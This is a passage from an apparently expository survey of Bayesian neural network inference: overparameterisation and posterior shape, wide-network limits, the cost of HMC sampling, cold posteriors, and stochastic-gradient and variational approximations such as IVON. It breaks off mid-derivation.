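### Why redundant weights come to resemble the prior

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, argue that redundancy makes the posterior smoother. Their simplest case has one input, $M$ hidden units without any non-linearity, and one output:

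$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m\,x = \beta x.$$

The earlier network $y = abx$ is the case $M = 1$. The function depends only on $\beta$, the dot product of $a$ and $b$, so many settings of the $2M$ weights give the same function. For example, $\beta$ stays the same if we reorder the pairs, multiply $a_m$ by any nonzero number and divide $b_m$ by it, or rotate the vectors $a$ and $b$ together.

A Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$ for every weight is unchanged by all of these symmetries except rescaling. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both have a product of 1, but their squares sum to 2 and about 16. With $\tau = 1$, the second pair has about a thousandth of the first one's prior density. Among pairs with the same product, the prior therefore favors those whose weights are similar in magnitude.

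Now suppose the data determine $\beta$ exactly. The sign symmetry makes every weight zero on average. The $M$ products $a_m b_m$ must add up to $\beta$, and reordering makes them all alike, so each averages $\beta/M$. Since the weights have a mean of zero, this is also the covariance between $a_m$ and $b_m$. The variance of each weight meanwhile approaches the prior's. With $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, an exact calculation gives:

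| Hidden units | Variance of each weight | Covariance within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.01 |

Kobialka and colleagues state that the gap between the weight variance and $\tau^2$ shrinks as $1/M^2$, but in this calculation it shrinks as $1/M$. When $\beta = 0$, for example, the list $b$ must be perpendicular to $a$, which removes one of its $M$ directions and leaves a variance of $\tau^2(1 - 1/M)$. The conclusion still holds, but convergence is slower. A plot of one weight in a pair against the other shows a butterfly shape when $M = 1$ and an almost round cloud when $M$ is large.

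The data have fixed one combination of the weights but left each individual weight almost free. With 100 units, each pair has a covariance of only 0.01, but the hundred products add up to exactly 1. Under the prior alone, their sum would have a standard deviation of 10. An approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot represent this combination, and *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an approximation can fail completely in wide networks.

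ReLU networks have a similar redundancy. A unit can be split into several copies, where copy $m$ contributes a fraction $\rho_m$ of the original unit's output and the fractions add up to 1. Multiplying each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$ preserves both the network's function and the sum of squared weights. This leaves the likelihood and the Gaussian prior unchanged, so the posterior density is unchanged too. A and B can therefore swap places through a spare unit without the posterior density dropping along the way.

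Kobialka and colleagues derive how the strength divides among the copies in a network with one hidden layer. The fractions follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. For two copies and one input, every split is equally likely. With nine inputs, each copy's share clusters around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.15. As the number of copies $M$ grows, typical weights in this analysis shrink as $1/\sqrt M$, and the covariance between weights in different copies shrinks as $1/M^2$.

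A local Gaussian can approximate the posterior of a deeper network. With one output and 1,000 training examples, small weight changes can affect the training predictions in at most 1,000 independent directions. Under this approximation, the posterior of a network with 100,000 weights therefore keeps the prior's variance in at least 99,000 directions.

Kobialka and colleagues used up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains. In small ReLU networks, the chains stayed at distinct peaks. In larger networks, the distributions of individual weights overlapped and looked more like the prior, except in the first and last layers, which remained irregular. The sampled functions also became more varied, but the researchers caution that this may come from the extra flexibility of a larger network rather than from a smoother posterior.

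They also suggest one way width could keep samplers from getting stuck. If a one-input ReLU network receives only positive inputs, and its first-layer weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, all $M$ units are inactive with probability $2^{-M}$. The gradient then vanishes and can't guide the sampler. This probability falls from 25% for two units to about 0.1% for ten. But this mechanism can't explain the failures Sommer and colleagues saw, because their ReLU chains failed much more often with 64 units than with two.

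Predictive quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network on a small regression problem and for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. This shows that a few chains give most of the predictive benefit, but not that the posterior's peaks are connected or that the chains weight them correctly. Kobialka and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that sampling can characterise the posterior in practice, but it would happen even if the posterior had a million isolated peaks. If each chain landed on one of them at random, averaging $m$ chains would leave $1/m$ of the squared error due to that randomness, or 10% after ten chains and 5% after twenty.

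The theory for ReLU networks has a similar limit, because it describes the posterior only near the smallest weights that fit the data. In the linear network with 100 units, $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the shortest weight vector that fits has a length of about 1.4, while typical posterior samples have a length of about 14. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is local and that the extra dimensions from overparameterisation could make sampling inefficient, though they cite newer samplers that work well in many dimensions under certain assumptions. Most of their networks were far smaller than those in current use.

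### The limit of infinite width

The posterior is simplest at infinite width. If the prior variance of the last layer's weights is inversely proportional to the width, the output is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, this sum is approximately Gaussian, and the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows.

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the posterior over functions also converges. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood, which depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. If the distribution of those outputs converges, so does the reweighted distribution, as long as the likelihood is continuous and bounded. With Gaussian noise, the limit is a Gaussian process with an exact formula. With class labels, the posterior still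 converges, but the limit is not Gaussian.

They checked this on a small dataset by drawing two million weight settings from the prior and keeping each with a probability given by its likelihood. This method produces exact posterior samples, but it would reject almost every draw on a larger dataset. As the width of a three-hidden-layer network grew from 1 to 1,000, the mean and variance of its predictions approached those of the Gaussian process. Epistemic uncertainty remains in this limit, unlike the disagreement in Dern and colleagues' ensembles, which disappears.

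The proof concerns functions, and a sampler still has to work with weights. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, found a change of variables that simplifies the weights as well. If the hidden layers are held fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the last layer is a linear model, whose posterior is Gaussian with a known mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They replace the last layer's weights $\theta$ by

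$$\varphi = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\theta - \mu)$$

and leave the other weights alone. As the width grows, the posterior over all the new variables approaches a standard Gaussian, which is about the easiest distribution to sample.

The change of variables helps because the original posterior is narrow in some directions and wide in others. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a single observation can shrink the posterior standard deviation along one direction from 1 to about 0.1. Steps small enough for that direction are much too small for the others. After the change of variables, one step size works for all directions.

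Hron and colleagues measured the improvement from the change of variables by effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be as informative as a chain's correlated samples. For a fully connected network 1,024 units wide, effective sample size per step rose about 50-fold with 256 CIFAR-10 images and about tenfold with 40,960. For a ResNet, it rose at least tenfold with about 1,000 images but did not improve with about 10,000, possibly because neither chain had come close to equilibrium after three million steps.

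Even with a standard Gaussian target, a poorly chosen proposal fails in many dimensions. Adding independent noise of size $s$ to each of $D$ variables typically lowers the density by a factor of about $e^{-s^2D/2}$, which is $e^{-50}$ for $s = 0.1$ and $D = 10{,}000$. The sampler then rejects nearly every move. Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, use a proposal that shrinks the current position slightly before adding noise $\varepsilon$:

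$$\varphi_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{1-s^2}\;\varphi + s\,\varepsilon.$$

"Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks" studies the preconditioned Crank-Nicolson sampler, whose proposed moves leave a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. The paper applies it after a change of variables, introduced by Hron and colleagues, that brings the posterior over the weights closer to a standard Gaussian as the network widens. It proves that in these variables the probability of accepting a move approaches 1 as the width grows, for any fixed step size. In tests with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units, the acceptance rate rose steadily with width, while that of a standard gradient-based sampler generally fell. More dimensions are therefore not an obstacle in themselves if the posterior has a simple shape and the sampler suits it.

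However, the theory behind both methods assumes that the network's width is large compared with the dataset. Pezzetti and colleagues used only 256 images, which is fewer than the number of units in even their narrowest network. Hidden layers usually have hundreds or thousands of units, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

The infinite-width network also loses much of what makes neural networks useful, because it can't learn features. The architecture and the prior fix its kernel before any data arrive, so training changes only the predictions. The posterior also treats multiple outputs as independent, so examples of one label can't help the network learn features for another. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls this assumption "absurdly stubborn". Large pretrained models detected unfamiliar images better because of their learned features, and a posterior that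 is easy to sample because its features are fixed would lack that advantage.

### Where sampling stays hard

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. The networks were fully connected, with up to about ten hidden layers, usually of 200 units each. The infinite-width theory became less accurate as layers or training examples were added. An approximate theory that rescales the Gaussian-process kernel accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference in training and test error.

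With a single output and little noise, the rescaling changes the variance of the predictions but leaves their mean almost unchanged. Treating a real network as infinitely wide can therefore give the wrong uncertainty even when the mean prediction is about right.

Sampling worked well in most of these experiments. With about a million weights, the distributions of predictions from independent chains matched even for individual test images. Larger networks and more examples per unit slowed sampling, but it remained practical at the sizes tested.

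The exception occurred in ReLU networks with at least six hidden layers, 2.5 training examples per unit in each layer, and a noise variance of 0.01. The loss held steady for up to millions of steps, as if the chains had reached equilibrium, then dropped abruptly to a new level. Baglioni and colleagues saw this with four different samplers, and never saw a chain move back up. The drop became sharper when they enlarged the network and the dataset in the same proportion, so small network size does not explain it. They know of no mechanism that does.

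Several chains on such a plateau could agree with one another, giving an $\hat R$ close to 1, even though none had reached the true posterior. This false equilibrium appeared only when the network was deep and the data were plentiful for its width, so the number of weights does not seem to be the cause. The finding is worrying because networks in practical use often have more layers and more training examples per unit than these, though small fully connected networks may be a poor guide to them.

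## What it costs to sample the posterior and what the samples buy

Izmailov and colleagues spent about 61 million passes over the training data to sample the posterior of one small image classifier. They wanted to find out how an accurate Bayesian model average behaves, not to propose a practical method. They chose HMC because its samples come from the true posterior if it runs long enough. Anyone who wants to do the same for a larger network needs to know which parts of the computation grow with network size and how useful the samples are.

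### How HMC draws a sample

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is

$$U(w) = -\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \ln p(w),$$

so plausible weight settings lie in the valleys. Each new sample takes three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum $v$, with one standard Gaussian number for each weight. This gives the particle a kick in a random direction.
2. Follow the particle for many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each step changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$, moves the weights by $\Delta v$, and then changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again at the new position.
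3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise, return to the old position and count it again.

A perfect simulation would keep the energy constant, and the sampler would accept every move. Finite steps cause errors, which the last stage corrects for by rejecting some of the moves that raise the energy. If the energy has risen by 1, for example, the sampler accepts the move 37% of the time.

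The particle has to travel far enough for the new sample to be nearly independent of the last one. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle would oscillate with a period of $2\pi\alpha$, and after a quarter period its position would depend only on the random kick. Izmailov and colleagues therefore set the path length to $\pi\alpha/2$, with $\alpha$ taken from the prior. On CIFAR-10 their prior variance was 1/5, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.447$ and a path length of about 0.702. With a step size of $\Delta = 10^{-5}$, one path takes 70,248 steps.

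Every step needs a gradient computed from the whole training set. Each chain discarded its first 50 samples as burn-in, the period before a chain settles down, and kept the next 240. With three chains, the total was

$$70{,}248 \times 290 \times 3 \approx 61 \text{ million passes.}$$

The network was a 20-layer ResNet with about 270,000 weights, and the training set had 40,960 images. On 512 Google TPU devices, one sample took about an hour, so a chain of 290 took about 12 days. The deep ensemble of 50 networks used for comparison needed 25,000 passes, about 2,400 times fewer.

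### Where the cost comes from

The compute needed for one gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of examples. Ordinary training needs a similar amount per pass, so this growth makes large networks compute-intensive but does not by itself make sampling them especially hard.

The number of steps can also grow, because the energy errors of all the weights add up. If the errors of $d$ weights are independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt d$, and the sampler has to take smaller steps to keep its acceptance rate, by an amount that depends on the sampler. A random-walk sampler adds noise to the weights without using the gradient. A Langevin sampler takes one gradient step and adds noise. Both keep changing direction at random, so covering ten times the distance takes a hundred times as many steps. HMC keeps moving in a consistent direction and needs only ten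 times as many.

| Sampler | Error per weight | Largest usable step | Steps per independent sample | Increase from a million to a billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | $\Delta$ | $d^{-1/2}$ | $d$ | 1,000-fold |
| Langevin | $\Delta^3$ | $d^{-1/6}$ | $d^{1/3}$ | 10-fold |
| HMC | $\Delta^2$ | $d^{-1/4}$ | $d^{1/4}$ | 5.6-fold |

These standard idealised rates assume that the weights are independent and identically distributed and that the chain has already reached equilibrium. A network of 270,000 weights would need a few dozen steps per sample at the HMC rate. The real network took 70,248, so the posterior's mix of narrow and wide directions seems to account for far more of the steps than the number of weights does. When the researchers tried steps ten times as large, the average acceptance rate fell from 72% to 22%.

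In practice, however, network size matters. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its own path length, with a method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. NUTS needed about a hundred times as many operations, and its running time increased disproportionately as the networks grew.

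Running more chains multiplies the computation, although they can run in parallel. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

Samples of a small network take little storage. At four bytes per weight, all 720 samples of the ResNet take up less than a gigabyte. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten samples take up 1.4 terabytes and 720 would take up about 100 terabytes.

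Using the samples takes more resources than storing them, because every prediction needs a forward pass through each one. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight, so the 70-billion-weight model needs about 140 billion operations for each token it generates, and ten samples need 1.4 trillion. Ten copies can run in parallel without much delay, but holding their weights alone takes 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with two for a single copy. A ten-member deep ensemble needs the same storage and computation for inference. Sampling needs more only because people usually keep far more than ten samples.

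Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, regard making predictions as the main practical bottleneck once sampling is efficient. They estimate that recent sampled networks can take up to a thousand times as long to run as a single network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They recommend saving nearly all the samples on cheap disks and then compressing them into a smaller, more informative set, though methods for this compression are still at an early stage.

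### What the expense bought

HMC classified 89.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the 50-member ensemble and 83.4% for a single network. It also had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews. Its calibration was similar to that of the other averaging methods. Individual samples could be very overconfident, and for some images the probability assigned to the true label swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along the chain. The average of such predictions can still be well calibrated.

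Izmailov and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, because it has no clean Bayesian interpretation. With augmentation, a single 20-layer ResNet usually classifies about 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a developer who cared only about accuracy could have beaten HMC's accuracy with one ordinary training run.

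The gain in detecting unfamiliar images was small. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. HMC and the ensemble used plain confidence as the detection score.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Ensemble of 50 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

A distance score that needs only one trained network did better than 720 posterior samples on both tests. This suggests that someone who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar images should look at the features first. The posterior may still contain the relevant information, because confidence mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and the researchers did not report a score based on disagreement between samples alone.

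On corrupted images, HMC did worst of all the methods tested. Its average accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 71.0% for a single network, and when the corruption was severe, the single network was clearly better than HMC. This was surprising because robustness to shifted data is one of the usual arguments for Bayesian methods.

A likely reason is that the posterior leaves many weights almost as random as they were under the prior. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The weight attached to it never affects the training predictions, so the data cannot constrain it and each posterior sample gives it a random value. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the same weight towards zero. If noise brightens that pixel in a test image, the sampled networks' outputs change at random, while the ordinary network's output hardly changes. If this explanation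 is right, approximating the posterior more accurately does not help, because the random values follow from the prior and the data. A larger network could be more affected, since the data leave more directions in its weight space unconstrained.

### Whether the true posterior predicts well

There is an older and more basic doubt about the value of accurate sampling. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the Bayes posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved considerably when they sharpened the posterior to

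$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \bigl[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

with a temperature $T$ well below 1. This temperature acts on the distribution of the weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling. If one weight setting has 1.5 times the posterior density of another, it has 58 times the density at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, only the single best setting counts. The benefit of a "cold posterior" therefore looks like evidence against Bayesian averaging, and Wenzel and colleagues asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior is poor.

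Izmailov and colleagues tested the claim with HMC. On the film reviews, they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors had slightly better calibration. They then reran the original code on images and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. Augmentation shows the network several versions of each image, but the likelihood still counts the image once. This makes the posterior wider than the evidence warrants, and cooling partly corrects it.

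Augmentation does not seem to be the only cause. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) points out that dataset builders often keep only images whose label is almost certain to be correct. If three people independently labelled an image and the builders kept it because all three agreed, a model that gives the label a probability of 0.8 should give the agreement a probability of $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The usual likelihood uses 0.8, which undercounts the evidence. When Aitchison added noise to the labels, the benefit of cooling vanished and eventually reversed, as this theory predicts. But careful labelling can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10 has the same labels with or without augmentation.

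*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a way to unite these accounts by arguing that cooling helps only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data less closely than it should. A likelihood that undercounts the evidence would cause underfitting, and an unsuitable prior or a crude approximation could too.

The newest evidence points to the approximation as the source of the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven approximate methods with four kinds of prior on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The results depended heavily on the method and little on the prior. Cooling helped most with methods that fit an independent Gaussian to every weight, and had little effect on methods that train several networks together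 and push their weights apart.

Redundant weights may explain why cooling helps approximations that treat the weights as independent. These approximations lose the combinations of weights that the data fix, so their predictions vary too much, and cooling reduces that variation. Larger networks have more redundant weights, so they might need more cooling under such methods, but Cheng and colleagues did not vary network size within a dataset. They also chose training settings by accuracy, which may not suit a comparison of uncertainty estimates.

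The claim that the true posterior of a neural network generally predicts badly has not held up for small networks trained without data augmentation. Many approximate methods do still work better when the posterior is cooled. Wilson and Izmailov call this "neither surprising nor discouraging", because statisticians have long tempered posteriors when they distrust the model. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023), by Pitas and Arbel, notes that the conditions under which tempering is needed have been hard to pin down. Whether the true posterior of a large network predicts badly remains an open question, because nobody can yet compare temperatures on large networks with a sampler as accurate as HMC.

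Cooling also improved HMC's results on corrupted images. That fits the black-pixel explanation, since the variance of a weight that the data don't constrain is proportional to $T$.

### Sampling with part of the data at a time

Ordinary training avoids full passes by estimating each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random part of the data. Samplers can do the same. As the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recounts, Welling and Teh introduced stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) in 2011. It adds a calibrated amount of noise to each training update:

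$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\hat g(w) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the mini-batch estimate of $\nabla U$, scaled up to the full dataset, and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. With batches of 80 images, a pass over 40,960 images gives 512 steps instead of one.

The saving comes with bias. SGLD normally leaves out the accept-or-reject stage, since the exact test would need the whole dataset, so nothing corrects the error from finite steps. The random choice of images also adds noise beyond the calibrated amount. For a single weight whose true posterior is a standard Gaussian, if the gradient estimate has variance $V$, the samples end up with variance

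$$\frac{1+\varepsilon V/4}{1-\varepsilon/4}$$

instead of 1. With $V = 100$, this is 3.59 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1.025 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Smaller steps remove the bias, but the chain then takes about a hundred times as many steps to forget where it started.

Izmailov and colleagues compared several such samplers with HMC on CIFAR-10. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum, and its cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images that a method labels the same way as HMC. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

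| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |

SGLD came within 0.3 percentage points of HMC's accuracy with about one two-thousandth of the passes. But its predicted labels matched HMC's no more often than the deep ensemble's did, so its accuracy doesn't show that it sampled the posterior well. Among the four samplers, those that agreed more with HMC did worse on corrupted images. The methods that need less computation may be useful partly because of how they depart from the posterior.

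Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the bias by going through the mini-batches in a random order and then in reverse, so that the leading errors cancel. They prove that the bias is at most proportional to $h^2\sqrt d$ for step size $h$. Halving the step therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas it only halves the bias of ordinary mini-batch methods. To keep the bound constant as the network grows, $h$ must shrink as $d^{-1/4}$, the same slow rate as for HMC.

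The proof requires a posterior with a single, well-behaved peak, which neural networks don't have. Paulin and colleagues get closer to that condition by adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards an already trained solution. Each chain then explores only the neighbourhood of that solution, so they start chains from several independently trained solutions to get more varied samples. Each chain took 40 passes over the data after 20 passes of training. Averaging the samples clearly improved calibration over ensembles with the same number of networks, but accuracy rose only a little. The ensembles used about a third as much computation, so training more members might have achieved part of the gain.

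### Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles

In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) also start from trained networks but change how the particle moves. They train an ordinary deep ensemble and start one chain from each member. This warm start avoids the long search for a good region, during which many earlier chains got stuck.

The particle then moves at constant speed, and the gradient only steers it. With $u$ for the direction of travel, the equations are

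$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla\ln p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\right).$$

The factor $(I-uu^\top)$ removes any push along the direction of travel, so the speed stays at 1. The noise $dB$ gradually randomizes the particle's direction, at a rate set by $\eta$. If the path is followed exactly, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability for any $\eta$, even zero, whereas HMC needs its random kicks to do this.

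The method has no accept-or-reject stage. Exact motion would keep the total energy constant, so the method measures how much the energy fluctuates and adjusts the step size to keep that error small. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues argue that the remaining bias matters less than having too few samples or a bad starting point. Accepting this bias is sensible for prediction, but it gives up the guarantee that justified the computation HMC requires.

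Each chain takes 50,000 steps to warm up and tune and 10,000 to sample, with two gradients per step, or 120,000 gradients in all. NUTS needed about 1.1 million in the same tests. The measured speed-up was seven- to ninefold, except on the smallest dataset, where there was none, and it stayed about the same as networks and datasets grew. On bicycle rental data, sampling took 5.4 minutes on top of 5.7 minutes for training the ensemble, compared with 48 minutes for NUTS.

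The largest network had 106,190 weights and classified film reviews. Microcanonical sampling started from an ensemble of these networks and improved accuracy from 78.6% to 78.8% and log-likelihood from −0.507 to −0.491. The benefit may shrink as networks grow. On Fashion-MNIST, the log-likelihood gain was 0.056 for a network with 7,452 weights and 0.011 for one with 61,706. The larger network's ensemble was already much better, so sampling had less room to improve it.

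The 2025 method still needs the full dataset for every gradient. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use mini-batch noise in place of the added noise. They prove that this is harmless if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but real gradient noise varies by direction and biases the samples away from the posterior. To reduce this bias, they divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise. In a ten-dimensional test with correlated noise, this cut the squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, still far above the full-data version's 0.0001.

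Larger networks also made the sampler unstable. With 428,000 weights it diverged until the researchers added a rule that cancels any step with an unusually large energy error. With that rule it worked on a ResNet-18, where the samples reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0% for the ensemble. An older cyclical version of SGLD did just as well there, so the improvement comes from sampling around each trained network rather than from the microcanonical motion in particular.

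### The largest networks sampled so far

Sommer and Rügamer collect the larger examples from 2025 and 2026. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds one more, using SGLD as a baseline for another method.

| Network | Weights sampled | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Mini-batch microcanonical |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Mini-batch microcanonical |
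| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Symmetric mini-batch Langevin |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights in all | 218 million | SGHMC |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/32 | 305 million | SGLD |

The last two are less impressive than their size suggests. The Llama experiment sampled under 3% of the model's weights. It raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95 but slightly worsened the model's loss on English. For the ViT-L/32, the prior was centred on publicly available pretrained weights, so the samples describe uncertainty about the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. SGLD also had worse accuracy and uncertainty estimates there than the method under test.

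Developers of the strongest closed models don't publish model sizes, but the open Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, over 3,000 times as many as the ViT-L/32. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as long as training once a chain has a good starting point. They also argue that organisations able to train a model like GPT-5 could afford to store several copies, but accept that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners.

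Even for the largest laboratories, the comparison with training time may not hold for language models. Image classifiers go through their training data dozens or hundreds of times, so 40 more passes are feasible. A language model sees most of its pretraining text only about once. Forty passes over that text would take as much compute as 40 pretraining runs, and a single HMC sample with 70,248 steps would take as much as about 70,000 runs.

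## Cheaper approximations for large networks and what they leave out

When sampling the posterior of a large network would take too much computation, developers can fit a simple distribution to the posterior, usually a Gaussian, or treat most of the weights as known and model uncertainty only in the rest. Many methods for large networks do both.

The first obstacle is the Gaussian's covariance matrix, which has $P^2$ entries for $P$ weights, one for every pair. A diagonal covariance keeps only one variance per weight and assumes that the weights are independent. A low-rank version adds $k$ directions in which weights vary together, and needs about $(k+1)P$ numbers. At four bytes per number, with $k = 10$, the storage is:

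| Uncertain weights | Full | Diagonal | Diagonal plus 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 292 GB | 1.1 MB | 12 MB |
| 6 million | 144 TB | 24 MB | 264 MB |
| 7 billion | 196 million TB | 28 GB | 308 GB |

The top row uses the size of the ResNet that Izmailov and colleagues sampled. Doubling the number of weights quadruples the size of the full covariance but only doubles the other two.

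### Dropout and variational inference

Monte Carlo dropout needs no covariance matrix because it treats every plausible network as the trained one with some units removed. It stores nothing extra, but each prediction takes several forward passes, often ten. The user chooses how many units to remove, so more data narrows the spread of predictions only if training makes the network less sensitive to losing units.

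Variational inference searches a chosen family of distributions for the member $q$ that maximises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\bigr]}_{\text{fit to the data}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}.$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals the prior and grows as $q$ moves away from it. The usual family for $q$ is the mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and gives each one its own mean and standard deviation, so it stores $2P$ numbers.

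For years this worked poorly on anything but small networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made it practical with the optimiser IVON. At each step, IVON draws one weight setting from the current Gaussian, computes a mini-batch gradient there and uses it to update the means. It also keeps a running estimate $h$ of how sharply the loss curves along each weight, and sets that weight's standard deviation to

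$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h+\delta)}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior. With a million examples and $h+\delta = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.01.

Shen and colleagues trained language models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, at 125, 355 and 773 million parameters. Judging by their perplexities, the variational method IVON reached a lower loss than AdamW, a standard optimiser, by about 0.011, 0.028 and 0.031 nats per token, with nearly the same computation. So variational training can keep up with standard training at prediction as networks grow, at least up to this size, but these figures don't measure uncertainty.

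For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ECE was 0.038 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 0.035 with IVON's mean weights alone. It fell to 0.022 when the researchers averaged predictions over 64 posterior samples, so most of the improvement required 64 forward passes. They also compared several methods on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Log-likelihood | ECE | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
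|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.288 | 0.040 | 0.867 |
| Laplace, last layer only | −0.284 | 0.033 | 0.869 |
| Dropout | −0.242 | 0.008 | 0.880 |
| IVON | −0.219 | 0.008 | 0.892 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | −0.198 | 0.014 | not reported |

The ensemble had a better log-likelihood than any method using a single training run. Combining five IVON runs improved the log-likelihood further, to −0.179, but raised the ECE to 0.029. An earlier version of this combination won a 2021 competition that compared each method's predictions with those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs. By combining runs, the winning approximation covered several separate solutions, which a single Gaussian cannot do.

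### How a wide network can ignore its data

The independence assumption has a cost that grows with width. Take a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\,\phi(b_m x).$$

Suppose $\phi$ is odd, meaning $\phi(-t) = -\phi(t)$, and its slope never exceeds 1, as with tanh. Let $\bar a_m$ and $\bar b_m$ be the means that a mean-field Gaussian gives to the weights. Because $a_m$ and $b_m$ are independent, a unit's average contribution is the product of two averages. If $\bar b_m$ is zero, the positive and negative values of $\phi$ cancel out. Otherwise their average is at most $|\bar b_m x|$, so

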